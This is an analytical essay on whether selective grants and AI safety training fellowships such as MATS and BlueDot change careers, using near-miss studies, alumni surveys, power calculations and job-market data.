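The cut-off is also not strict, because NIH officials can pass over a well-scored application and fund one with a worse score. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, found that peer reviewers' judgements predicted good science and later independence better than officials' discretion did. They warned that regression discontinuity does not fit many systems of research funding and that researchers should use it with caution. The method can still work with some exceptions, which TFA also made, but frequent ones make its estimates less precise.

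### Early-career grants in the Netherlands

The cutoff is much sharper for the Veni, a €250,000 grant that the Dutch national research council gives to recent PhDs. In each competition, every winner has a higher score than every loser. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency for scientists who have already succeeded to succeed again, even when others are equally able.

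| Outcome | Near misses | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Bol and colleagues also added up what each group won in four large Dutch and European competitions. Not counting the original grant, narrow winners were about €40,000 ahead after four years and €180,000 ahead after eight, by which time they had received more than twice as much as the near misses. People one or two ranks apart on the same side of the funding cutoff did not differ significantly in later funding, so a small difference in ability probably doesn't explain the gap.

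Part of the gap arose because some near misses stopped applying. Of those who did apply for a mid-career grant, about 25% of near misses and 44% of narrow winners got one. If near misses had applied as often as winners and still succeeded a quarter of the time, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, closing a little under a third of the gap. The true share may be smaller, because the near misses who stopped applying may have had weaker prospects than those who tried again.

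Bol and colleagues checked whether applicants who narrowly missed the grant had stopped applying because they had left academia or moved abroad, and found that this did not explain the difference in applications between them and the winners. The grant therefore did little or nothing to keep people in academic research, although it greatly improved their position within it.

The grant also had no detectable effect on the amount or influence of the winners' research. Publications and citations rose steadily with applicants' rank, with no jump at the funding cutoff before or after the competition. The winners may have had more success later because the first grant impressed reviewers, or because it gave the winners time to write a better proposal.

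The British study *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found a similar pattern. Winners of early-career medical grants went on to attract more research income, but showed no other overall difference in academic output. Among women, however, winners improved their citations and their influence in their field more than non-winners did.

### American scientists who missed an early grant

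In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) studied rejection among scientists who applied for R01 grants between 1990 and 2005. The grants were worth an average of $1.3 million over five years, and all the scientists had made their first NIH application within the previous three years. The study compared 561 narrow winners with 623 near misses. The two groups did not differ detectably on any of 11 characteristics, including sex, earlier publications and the standing of their institutions.

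Wang and colleagues counted applicants as having left the NIH system if they never again applied for or received an NIH grant. Missing a grant raised the chance of leaving by 12.6 percentage points over the next ten years.

But among those who remained, the near misses did better than the winners. Both groups published about the same number of papers per person. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits (among the most-cited 5% in their field and year), compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The gap was similar in the next five years. Near misses also received an average of $290,000 less from the NIH in the first five years, and Wang and colleagues found no sign that they had made up the difference from other funders.

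The Dutch applicants who narrowly missed fell behind, while the American ones seemed to pull ahead. Most of this conflict arises because the studies compared different groups. Bol and colleagues followed all the applicants near the line, whether or not they applied again, and found that rejection did not change their citations. Wang and colleagues followed everyone to see who disappeared, but left out the ones who disappeared when they compared hit papers. Both studies found, when they followed everyone, that rejection made people less likely to seek more grants.

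Some of the people who disappeared may also have been like the Dutch near misses, who stopped applying but stayed in academia. An American scientist who gives up on the NIH and works on a colleague's grant would count as having disappeared. The number who left research because of the rejection could therefore be much smaller than 12.6 in 100.

### Comparing only those who remain

Two groups that are alike when the funder decides may differ later if different kinds of people drop out of each. Suppose 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses write 25 papers each. In both groups, research goes well for 50 people, who produce six hits each, and badly for the other 50, who produce one hit each. Rejection has no effect on anyone's work, and 14% of each group's papers are hits.

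Suppose ten winners stop applying for grants, five from each half of the group, and so do 22 near misses, all of whom had research that was going badly. The third row of the table shows a correction that Wang and colleagues used.

| People still applying | Research going well | Research going badly | Share of papers that are hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow winners | 45 | 45 | 14.0% |
| Near misses | 50 | 28 | 16.8% |
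| Narrow winners, after removing 12 more | 45 | 33 | 15.5% |

The near misses who remain look better by 2.8 percentage points, the same as the real gap in the first five years, even though rejection did not improve them. A comparison of all 100 people in each group would show no difference.

Wang and colleagues called this problem the screening hypothesis. They first tested it by comparing the earlier records of the near misses and winners who remained, and found no difference. This is evidence that rejection didn't drive out people who had been weaker from the start. But it can't rule out the process in the example, where people decide whether to continue based on how their research goes after the rejection.

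In their second test, Wang and colleagues removed winners until the same share of each group remained, choosing those who went on to publish the fewest hits but the most papers. This deliberately biased the comparison in the winners' favor. The near misses' odds of a hit were still about 1.17 times as high as the winners'. Before the correction, they were 1.25 times as high in the first five years and 1.19 times as high in the next five. Wang and colleagues concluded that screening might explain part of the gap but not all of it, and that failure itself seemed to have improved people's work.

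That conclusion is too strong, as the third row shows. In the example, the whole gap comes from screening, yet removing 12 winners whose research went badly only narrows it from 2.8 points to 1.3. The correction offsets the larger number of near misses who left. It doesn't account for the ten winners who had already left, half of whom were doing well, whereas no successful near miss left. Real careers vary more than this, and removing the very worst records could also correct too much. So the test can't determine how much of the gap is due to screening.

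The regression discontinuity in the same paper does not solve the problem either, because it includes only scientists who remained active. Among them, a near miss raised the chance of a hit paper by an estimated 6.1 percentage points over ten years. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are comparable at the time of the decision, but the two groups may no longer be comparable once the analysis drops those who later became inactive.

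To explain how rejection might have helped, Wang and colleagues also checked whether near misses had found better collaborators, changed institutions or moved into new topics. Near misses had a slight tendency to move into fashionable topics, but this did not account for the gap. The researchers suggested that the cause might be effort or determination, which publication records don't show. But if the near misses had not changed and the less successful ones had left, the lack of a visible cause would be at least as easy to explain.

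A larger replication supports that reading. The Research on Research Institute's statement *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* reports that people whose first application failed had a higher citation impact when they applied again than people who had succeeded the first time. But the institute thinks this is probably selection bias, because people without funding are more likely to reapply if their research has gone well in the meantime. The replication also confirmed the Matthew effect.

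Even if the American result came entirely from what applicants learned by failing, rejecting more people would hardly increase the number of important papers. Suppose 90 of every 100 winners stayed in the NIH system, which would mean that about 77 of every 100 near misses did. If those who stayed published equal numbers of papers per person, the near misses' higher hit rate would give them only about 4% more hits in total. Wang and colleagues caution against deliberately putting obstacles in the way of young scientists.

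### Grants from a limited budget

All of these researchers compared winners with non-winners, and most of the awards came from limited budgets. This matters particularly for the Dutch results, in which narrow winners of an early grant were 16 percentage points more likely than near misses to win a mid-career grant later. The research council had limited money for mid-career grants, so most of these additional winners probably displaced other scientists. The same is likely true of professorships, since a university that appoints one person to a chair does not usually create a second one for the runner-up. The winners benefited, but d is close to one, and the net addition to Dutch science could be close to zero.

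Papers are different, because one scientist can publish without taking another's place. The extra paper that Jacob and Lefgren found could be a net addition to science, but that depends on how the NIH would otherwise have spent the money and who would otherwise have held the research jobs that unsuccessful applicants took. *Long-term effects from early exposure to research* similarly can't show whether medical schools would have filled the same research posts with other people.

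*Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* calls measuring the actual returns to such programs "a monumental challenge" and instead asks whether early training keeps scientists competing for NIH grants when they otherwise would not. That question is reasonable for an agency that worries about losing people it has trained, but answering it would not show whether the programs raise a field's total output. To detect such a rise, researchers would need to compare whole fields or regions that received different numbers of fellowships.

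As a remedy, Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost almost nothing. Those who narrowly missed might then apply again instead of assuming they have no chance. With the same budget, the number of grants would not change, but the funder would have more good applicants to choose from, and fewer able scientists would stop competing because they once ranked one or two places too low.

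## How AI safety training programs measure their effect

AI safety training programs are newer than the NIH's fellowships, but many also choose people by scoring far more applicants than they can take. MATS, one of the largest, pairs people with experienced researchers who mentor them through a research project. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round and about 120 received offers, according to MATS (2026). BlueDot Impact teaches AI safety courses. A forerunner of its main course cost £440 per student, and 342 of the 450 applicants received offers. AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018, puts participants into research teams and runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year.

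Some people go through more than one program. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, 80% of whom now work in AI safety. It records 13 links between MATS and SPAR, another mentoring program, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. If two programs count the same researcher as a recruit, adding their totals counts that person twice. The overlap also affects p0, the share who would have entered the field anyway, because some people MATS turned away would have found a place in another program.

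### What 17 programs publish

In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programs audited what 17 of them, including these three, had published about their results. By the auditor's count, at least $70 million had gone into such programs.

| Practice | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Publishing a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Choosing outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
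| Publishing a full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Publishing the response rate of the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Publishing caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

Every program that mentioned a counterfactual had asked its own participants about it. Most of the other figures were versions of p1, the share of participants working in the field afterwards. For example, LASR Labs told potential applicants that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos told donors that 70% of its alumni (58 of 83) had succeeded. BlueDot reported that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but didn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates.

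The organisers of BlueDot's forerunner course estimated that 18 of the 342 people they accepted (5%) were already working on AI safety, then counted how many were doing so later. This before-and-after comparison may overstate the course's effect, because people who sign up for a course on AI safety may already be heading into the field. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, made the same point in 2024 and concluded that organisers could never know what participants would have done without it. That is too pessimistic for a program that turns away good applicants, since it can find out what happened to them.

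AI Safety Camp paid for an outside assessment and published it. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton (2024) estimated the cost of each new researcher the camp produced, but warned that participants who seemed to have moved into the field might have done so without the camp. Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that the camp commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had less reason to commission one.

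The audit covered only what programs had made public. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Those investigations may be better than anything in the table, but nobody outside can check how they estimated p0. The funder does publish some totals. In a retrospective on its grants to career programs, many outside AI safety, it estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit. It also noted that applicants varied widely in how they tracked their outcomes, so the figure probably depends on data of very uneven quality.

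ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and was not among the 17, responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had used in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, an adjustment for people who did not reply and a full cost per outcome. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good said it aimed to include one for its next cohort. Kidd said MATS was also working on an updated analysis.

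### MATS's alumni surveys

MATS has published more than most programs. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four rounds, and 72 replied, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning in alignment or control, which are branches of AI safety research, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The share for all alumni would be 36% if none of the people who didn't reply were doing such work, and 90% if all of them were.

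The total also depends on what counts as entering the profession. Independent researchers often live on short grants, and one respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years without finding one that fitted. Getting a job is a stricter test. Of the respondents, 54% had got past the first round of interviews for a job, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer, which is about 25 people at most. Only 8% said MATS had not contributed to their progress in these applications, but a useful line on a CV would count as a contribution even if the person would have got the job without it.

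In MATS's best-known counterfactual figure, 78% of survey respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Since only 68% had published any alignment research, the 78% presumably refers to those who had, or about 38 people. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, a web forum.

Combining the two answers makes the figure hard to interpret. Suppose "probably" means an 80% chance that the work would not have existed and "possibly" means 20%. If all 78 in every 100 authors who gave either answer said "probably", MATS would be responsible for about 62 publications per 100 authors. If they all said "possibly", it would be responsible for about 16. MATS could narrow this range by publishing the two answers separately. Readers still could not tell how many authors would have entered the field without MATS, because someone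 who would not have written a particular paper might have written a different one.

At the start of its winter 2023–24 round, MATS asked participants what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS did not exist, which comes closer to measuring p0. About 24% said they would be doing alignment research on their own, 13% said they would be doing it with a mentor, and 21% said they would be working at a technology company outside the field. So up to 37% expected to be doing alignment research anyway. Participants had not yet been through the program, so they had less reason to credit it with their success. But the question covered only one winter. Someone who would have spent it at a technology company might have moved into AI safety a year later, and someone researching alone might have run out of money and left.

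In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor considered this perhaps the most significant finding in the report, because people willing to do research unpaid seem the most likely to have entered the field anyway. The inference is plausible but weak. When MATS followed up on a similar result from an earlier survey, some alumni cited savings, a job to return to, or the free housing, food and office space. MATS also pointed out that alumni already knew how valuable the program had been, and that people for whom the stipend was too low had never joined. Some applicants could even be willing to take part unpaid because they see no other way to enter the field.

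The answers are better evidence about pay. Much of the stipend, like much of the Army's bonus money, was going to people who would have come for less. MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour in winter 2023–24, which let the program take about 18 more people on the same budget.

Some alumni credited MATS with the existence of their organisations. Marius Hobbhahn said Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without it. The founders of Cadenza Labs said theirs probably would not exist in any form. Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded Timaeus, thought its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. A founder may know how the founding team met, so these statements could be more reliable than a general impression of how useful the program was. If they are right, they matter a lot because one organisation can employ dozens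 of people. But not all of its staff are additional entrants. Without Apollo, some would have worked for another AI safety group, and Hobbhahn might have started a different one.

A few respondents described effects in the other direction. One felt out of place in the AI safety community after MATS and became less involved, though they did not put all the blame on the program. People who left the field were probably less likely to answer the survey.

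A later MATS survey, from 2025, has similar problems. MATS warns that the 123 respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and that their opinions of what the program did for them are not a controlled estimate. The published summary says alumni credited connections and a stronger résumé more often than skills, but in its own data skills came first, with 32 mentions against 30 for résumés and 24 for connections. It also puts 94% of one group of 18 alumni at AI safety organisations and 100% at the companies building the most advanced AI. The two categories must overlap heavily, or someone has miscoded the answers. The employment figures need checking before anyone uses them as p1.

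### Whether participants can judge a program's effect

Better wording would not help much if people can't tell what a program did for them. Economists have tested this by asking participants in randomised trials, where the true average effect is known.

In *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017), McKenzie studied a Nigerian business plan competition that awarded $34 million in grants at random, about $50,000 to each winner. Over the next five years, winners were more likely than losers to start a firm and keep it going, and their firms employed more people. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (2018), McKenzie then asked winners to estimate their chance of running a firm if they had lost, and how many workers and how much in sales that firm would have. Losers answered the same questions about winning.

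Winners overestimated how much the grant had improved their chances of running a business and how much it had helped their firms grow. Losers were fairly accurate about the chance of running a firm, but McKenzie suggests this may be because the true effect was close to the largest possible, so any high guess would have been about right. Losers greatly overestimated how much a grant would have enlarged their firms. Researchers also could not use the answers to work out which kinds of people had gained most.

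Alumni of a training program are in the same position as the winners. Suppose 80 of every 100 alumni work in AI safety and 50 would have done so anyway, but their answers imply that only 30 would have. The program would report 50 additional entrants when the true number was 30.

*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2020) uses a randomised trial of job training under the US Job Training Partnership Act, which ran at 16 sites from the late 1980s. People who had been offered training were later asked whether they thought it had helped them. The trial gives only an average effect, so the researchers used two methods to estimate who had benefited more. In one, they estimated separate effects for different kinds of people and checked whether those who had gained most were also the most positive. In the other, they assumed that each person would have held the same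 rank in earnings with or without the training. They would then compare someone who earned more than 90% of the trained group, for example, with the person at the same rank in the untrained group.

Participants' opinions were unrelated to the estimated effects, but were related to how much training they had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had improved since before the program. People can observe these things directly, but they can't observe how they would have done without the program. For the same reason, an AI safety researcher with a good job might credit MATS even if they would have gotten the job anyway.

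Participants in one trial, however, had very accurate beliefs about its effects. The trial gave young women in poor neighbourhoods of Nairobi either cash or help to start a business. People may judge an effect better when it is large and quick, or when they can see how others fared without help. Founders and AI researchers have more information about their own job market than most trainees do. But nobody has tested AI safety alumni's beliefs against a randomised comparison, so we can't tell which of these groups they resemble.

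The same doubt applies to funders' surveys. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds such programs, argues that past programs had large effects on people now working on AI risk. Part of its evidence comes from surveys in which those people reported what influenced them. The surveys leave out participants who went on to do something else, and they too depend on respondents knowing what they would otherwise have done.

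The closest study with a comparison group is about conferences. In 2024 Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed people who attended EAGx, a conference series run by the effective altruism movement, which has long supported work on AI safety. They used difference-in-differences to compare attendees with other people. This method can't separate the effect of attending from the effect of a recent change of mind that led someone both to attend and to look for a new career. Because the conferences screen applicants, Fodor and Tidmarsh could instead have compared those who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, but they did not.

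### A near-miss study of AI safety programs

The auditor proposed that programs follow up on applicants who narrowly missed a place, as studies of research grants have done. The main outcome would be whether someone was working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and the second would be whether they had published. Researchers could find both on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings without surveying anyone. Because applicants gave their details for a different purpose, programs would need either new consent or a documented legal justification, and would have to remove names before the analysis. Future application forms could include a consent checkbox.

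Such a study would need many more people than most programs admit. Suppose 70% of participants and 50% of near misses end up in the field. The number needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

**n = 7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90**

This assumes that a lottery decided who got in. A regression discontinuity needs more people because researchers have to separate the effect of admission from the tendency of higher scorers to do better anyway. If scores are evenly spread on both sides of the cut-off and researchers fit a straight line to each side, they need about four times as many people, or 360 per group. If crossing the cut-off raises the chance of taking part by only 50 percentage points, the difference to detect falls from 20 points to 10, and they need roughly 1,500 per group.

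LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, so neither could do this alone. The auditor suggested pooling several programs, but that would produce an average across programs that may differ a lot, and it would not show which ones worked. If a study is too small, readers may take the lack of a significant result as proof that a program failed.

MATS has the most applicants, but its main scoring cut-off is not much use for measuring the program's effect. In 2026, MATS scored applications centrally and sent roughly the top 600 to its mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the ordinary way. People just above the cut-off therefore had almost no more chance of a place than people just below it. Some applicants advanced by other routes, including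 14 who had done very well on a coding test, and mentors ranked five of those 14.

Researchers could estimate the program's effect by comparing the last people to receive offers from each mentor with the first people on that mentor's waiting list, much as Bol and colleagues did within each Dutch grant competition. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list in 2026. With 60 people in each group, even a comparison as good as a lottery could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 percentage points or more. Two such rounds would be enough to detect a gap of 20 points.

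The comparison is fair only if the two groups are nearly equal in ability. MATS's own data provide some evidence that they are. In three earlier rounds, the information in applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants' work. However, mentors rated only people who got in, and differences between them and rejected applicants may be easier to predict than differences among those who got in. Mentors also use tests and interviews, which may be more informative than the application.

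Applicants who are narrowly rejected can also get in on a later attempt. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the about 2,200 applicants in 2026 had applied before. If many narrowly rejected applicants get in later, the study would measure the effect of an offer in one round, which is smaller than the effect of ever taking part.

Public career records could bias the result in the program's favour, as they may have done in the search for TFA applicants. MATS alumni have a good reason to list MATS and the research that followed, while a narrowly rejected applicant who spent a year on independent research may list nothing. Deciding which jobs count as AI safety also requires judgment. In the 2024 survey, one former participant described working on both alignment and pretraining (the first stage of building a language model) at Anthropic. The people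 who classify jobs should therefore not know who was admitted.

Even a perfect near-miss study would not measure displacement. The auditor suggested asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what the managers would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has come closest to this, reporting 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. These cases are evidence that the charity changed who got the job, but the organisation might have hired someone just as good without the charity's help.

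### The dispute with MATS

Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some of them would have entered the field anyway. It deliberately picks the best applicants, who would presumably take a better option, such as a full-time job at an AI safety organisation, if they had one. That is a reasonable argument that MATS was their best option at the time, but it is weak evidence of where they would have been two years later.

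The auditor pointed out that if a program aims to speed up careers, it could compare the time from decision to first job, which is easy to observe, between participants and near misses. This would test the claims in MATS's survey, where 10% of alumni said the program had brought their publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months. Many people in the field expect the most important work to happen within a few years, so starting two years sooner could matter a great deal.

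A commenter with experience in global health wanted MATS to go further and, for one round, randomise admission among its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors choose the fellows, and many would refuse to work with someone they had not picked. Mentors are unpaid volunteers, and strong ones are much scarcer than strong applicants, so even a slightly worse choice of fellow could waste a leading researcher's time. The results would also take 6 to 18 months, which is a long time for someone who expects AI to match human abilities within a few years.

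These objections apply to a lottery, and the auditor answered that studying past applicants would not change any admissions. It would not require waiting either, since people from the first rounds applied in 2021 and 2022. The obstacle is the quality of the records from those rounds. Mentors reviewed their own applicants before MATS began centralising its selection, so there may be no common score to compare. The 18-month results for the 2026 round will not be available until about the end of 2027.

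A lottery could also be much smaller than the one Kidd was resisting. Mentors could fill three quarters of the places as they do now, then name two applicants they would be equally happy to take for each of the remaining 30 places, with a coin toss deciding between them. After three rounds there would be 90 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, and no mentor would have worked with someone they did not want. Losing a place by coin toss would still be hard on an applicant, though applicants already win and lose places on small differences in noisy rankings.

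A harder problem is that both designs study borderline applicants. Someone who has rated hundreds of candidates for ML4Good and similar programs argued that a bootcamp of 15 people is really for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that no near-miss study would include those three. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, because making a brilliant researcher only 5% more likely to enter the field might still be worth more than having a large effect on an average one.

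The two sides also disagreed about who should evaluate MATS. Kidd thought Coefficient Giving might do it better than an independent evaluator, because the value of AI safety research depends on technical questions on which experts disagree. Critics answered that choosing between grants is a different task from measuring what one program caused. Kidd's argument is strongest for judging the value of someone's research, which takes much more expertise than finding out whether a rejected applicant now works in AI safety.

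The commenter with experience in global health also worried that a program could run the analysis privately and release it only if the results were favorable. To prevent this, the auditor recommended publishing the outcome definitions and method before anyone looks at the data.

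## Which findings apply to AI safety recruitment

None of the 17 audited AI safety programs has published a comparison with rejected applicants, so anyone estimating their effect has to rely on studies of soldiers, teachers and scientists. Some of those findings apply well to AI safety, but others depend on conditions the field lacks, most importantly a supply of unfilled jobs.

### Jobs and mentors

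The US military can usually take another qualified volunteer. The Army fell about 15,000 recruits short of its goal in 2022, so someone who enlisted that year because of an advertisement probably did not take another person's place. In AI safety, a new recruit is more likely to displace someone else, at least among junior researchers.

Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. Żurek had not yet published the research behind that figure, which is very large compared with estimates of the field's size. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, up from 400 in 2022. Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) found that research skills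 featured in 43% of the AI safety and security jobs advertised by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in the three years to March 2026.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Research fellows graduating in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 |
| Full-time equivalents in the field, 2025 | 1,100 |
| Average yearly growth of the field, 2022–25 | about 230 |
| Jobs advertised per year, 2023–26 | about 1,200 |
| Advertised jobs per year needing research skills | about 520 |

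Programs often report that about 80% of their alumni work in the field. If that held for everyone graduating in 2026, 1,600 to 2,000 of them would work in AI safety, more than the whole field in 2025. Some of them already worked in AI safety, and others will go straight into a second fellowship, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. The job board also misses posts that employers fill privately, and the number of advertisements has been rising. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) gives an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. But even with twice as many research jobs as the table suggests, there would be about two new graduates for each one.

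Many of those jobs also call for experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Most of the other titles didn't indicate a level of seniority, so some of those jobs may also have suited beginners. But the 6% includes any job with "fellow" or "intern" in the title, and some of those may be temporary training places.

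More money would not immediately solve the shortage of junior jobs. For MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, even when they could afford to hire, so they looked for people who needed little supervision. Some larger employers had supervisors but could not get approval for more staff. Employers also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, as AI does more of it.

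The evidence that military marketing increases total enlistment doesn't apply to junior AI safety research, where a fellowship may get someone a job, but probably one that another good applicant would have taken. The Dutch research grants are a closer comparison, because the winners' later success largely meant less success for other scientists.

Displacement should be much lower in jobs that employers struggle to fill. According to Żurek, these include research managers, senior operations staff and grantmakers, of whom only 30 to 60 work on AI safety worldwide. A good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Founders can create jobs too. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), an advertisement from a research institute that also runs fellowships, describes a shortage of organisations to do important work and offers would-be founders a year's salary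 and $150,000 in seed funding. If a founder hires five people who would otherwise have left the field, the program that recruited the founder has added six people. The net-additions formula can capture this only if d is negative.

AI auditing may be another exception. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff the independent audits that several proposed laws would require. A Massachusetts bill, for example, calls for yearly compliance audits and a separate risk evaluation of AI models about every four months. If it passes, a newly trained auditor could fill a post that would otherwise stay empty. Hiring an auditor from a safety research group would fill the post but leave that group a person short.

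The number of jobs could also grow quickly. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that nonprofits are preparing to expand because Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. New jobs would reduce displacement, but only as fast as organisations can find people to manage the new staff.

Even a recruit who displaces someone may do the job differently. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that if one person turns down an alignment job at a leading AI company, someone equally able who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. But different recruits may not produce different results. New York's Teaching Fellows had stronger academic backgrounds, yet their pupils did no better in mathematics. Motives might matter more in research, where people have some freedom to choose their problems, but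 nobody has measured this.

### Several programs, one person

When a new Navy recruiter signs ten people, the Army loses about three, so the Navy gains more people than the military as a whole does. Similarly, when several AI safety programs train the same person, the sum of their trainee counts is larger than the number of people trained.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives the best available figures on how many people attend more than one fellowship. Of the 647 alumni in Clay's dataset, 80 (12.4%) had done another fellowship beforehand and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards. In total, 139 had attended at least two. If every program counted everyone it had trained, these 647 people would be counted as at least 786 recruits, an overstatement of more than a fifth. The true overlap is probably larger, because Clay relied on LinkedIn and people may leave less prestigious programs off their profiles.

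About 20% of alumni from ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS alumni. A second fellowship is not necessarily wasteful, since some people may need six months of training to change careers instead of three. But if someone would not have entered the field without both programs, each program could correctly count that person as someone it added, and summing their results would count the same person twice.

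Clay's estimate that 80% of alumni work in AI safety is also rough, because Clay made it quickly, with help from AI tools and without a formal definition of AI safety work. About 30 alumni worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, and people disagree about whether such jobs help or harm safety.

As in military recruiting, a program can therefore gain more people than the field does. But the overlap can also make a program look less effective than it is, because some of the applicants it rejects will enter the field through another fellowship. Żurek suggests that rejection emails list similar programs and that organisers share details of promising applicants they could not take. If this worked, the field would gain people, but each program's measured effect would shrink.

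### Whom the money reaches

Most of the Army's bonus money went to people who would have enlisted anyway, and TFA's extra cash changed the decisions of only the neediest tenth of applicants. In autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. Because every fellow gets the same stipend, most of the money spent on any increase would probably go to fellows who would have come anyway.

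The Army and TFA both tested additions to an existing offer. Their results don't show what would happen if MATS stopped paying participants and they had to live on savings for ten weeks.

The TFA trial suggests that extra money would bring in more people if programs gave it to applicants who could not otherwise afford to switch careers. Loans worked as well as grants for TFA, partly because corps members were about to start a salaried job and could repay them. That may not hold in AI safety, where a fellow may finish a program with no job and have to wait months for a post or a grant. A fellow in that position has good reason to refuse a loan, so a grant to cover the gap might work better. No program has published a trial of different stipends, so it is unknown how many people this would bring in.

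Recruiting senior people costs far more. The residency that Anthropic (2026) offers to professors, technical founders and experienced engineers pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for six weeks to six months, or about $40,000 to $250,000 per resident. The field lacks such people, and applicants need no background in machine learning, so the program could reach some who had no other way in. But it would pay the same to people who had already decided to change careers. If they made up half of the residents, the program would cost twice as much per additional entrant as per resident.

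### Early outreach and late selection

California's fellowship mainly moved people who were already training to teach, while Maryland's high school course reached students earlier and probably brought in some who would not otherwise have become teachers.

Many AI safety fellowships select late, and Żurek finds that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If fellowships favour people with a record of commitment to AI safety, they will tend to pick those most likely to enter the field without help. Żurek points out that less committed participants may be more likely to leave, but that a program has more room to change their careers.

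A program with a higher placement rate can add fewer people to a field. Suppose one fellowship admits only committed people, of whom 85% end up in the field and 70% would have done so anyway. Another admits curious outsiders, of whom 40% end up in the field and 10% would have done so anyway. The first adds 15 people to the field per 100 participants, and the second adds 30.

Clay's data provide a little evidence that fellowships reach outsiders, since only about one in eight alumni had done an AI safety fellowship before. But the rest may have read about the subject for years or belonged to a university group.

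University groups are the closest equivalent to Maryland's course. They reach many students, and Kairos, the organisation that supports them, had only three employees until spring 2026, so they may share the course's low cost. However, a student who joins in 2026 might look for a job around 2030, when employers expect to need fewer juniors. Outreach to mid-career professionals would avoid this delay, but Żurek thinks the field has no way yet of doing it on a large scale.

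### The exceptional few

Program staff argue that a few exceptional people, whom the older cut-off studies leave out, produce most of a fellowship's value. This is the strongest reason to doubt that those studies apply to AI safety recruitment. It matters less for teaching, because a school needs an adult in every classroom and even an outstanding teacher can take only so many pupils. One researcher, however, can start an organisation that employs dozens of people or develop a method that everyone uses.

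How much this changes the estimate depends on how the program affects each group. Suppose the best three people in a bootcamp of 15 would produce 60% of the value if everyone entered the field, and the other 12 would produce 40%. Raising the chance of entry by 20 percentage points for the 12 would add 8% of the total possible value (0.2 × 40%). To add as much through the best three, the program would have to raise their chance of entry by about 13 points. If those three were nearly certain to enter anyway, most of the gain would come from the other 12. This calculation leaves out benefits other than entry, such as introducing two future co-founders, which could be worth far more even if both were already in the field.

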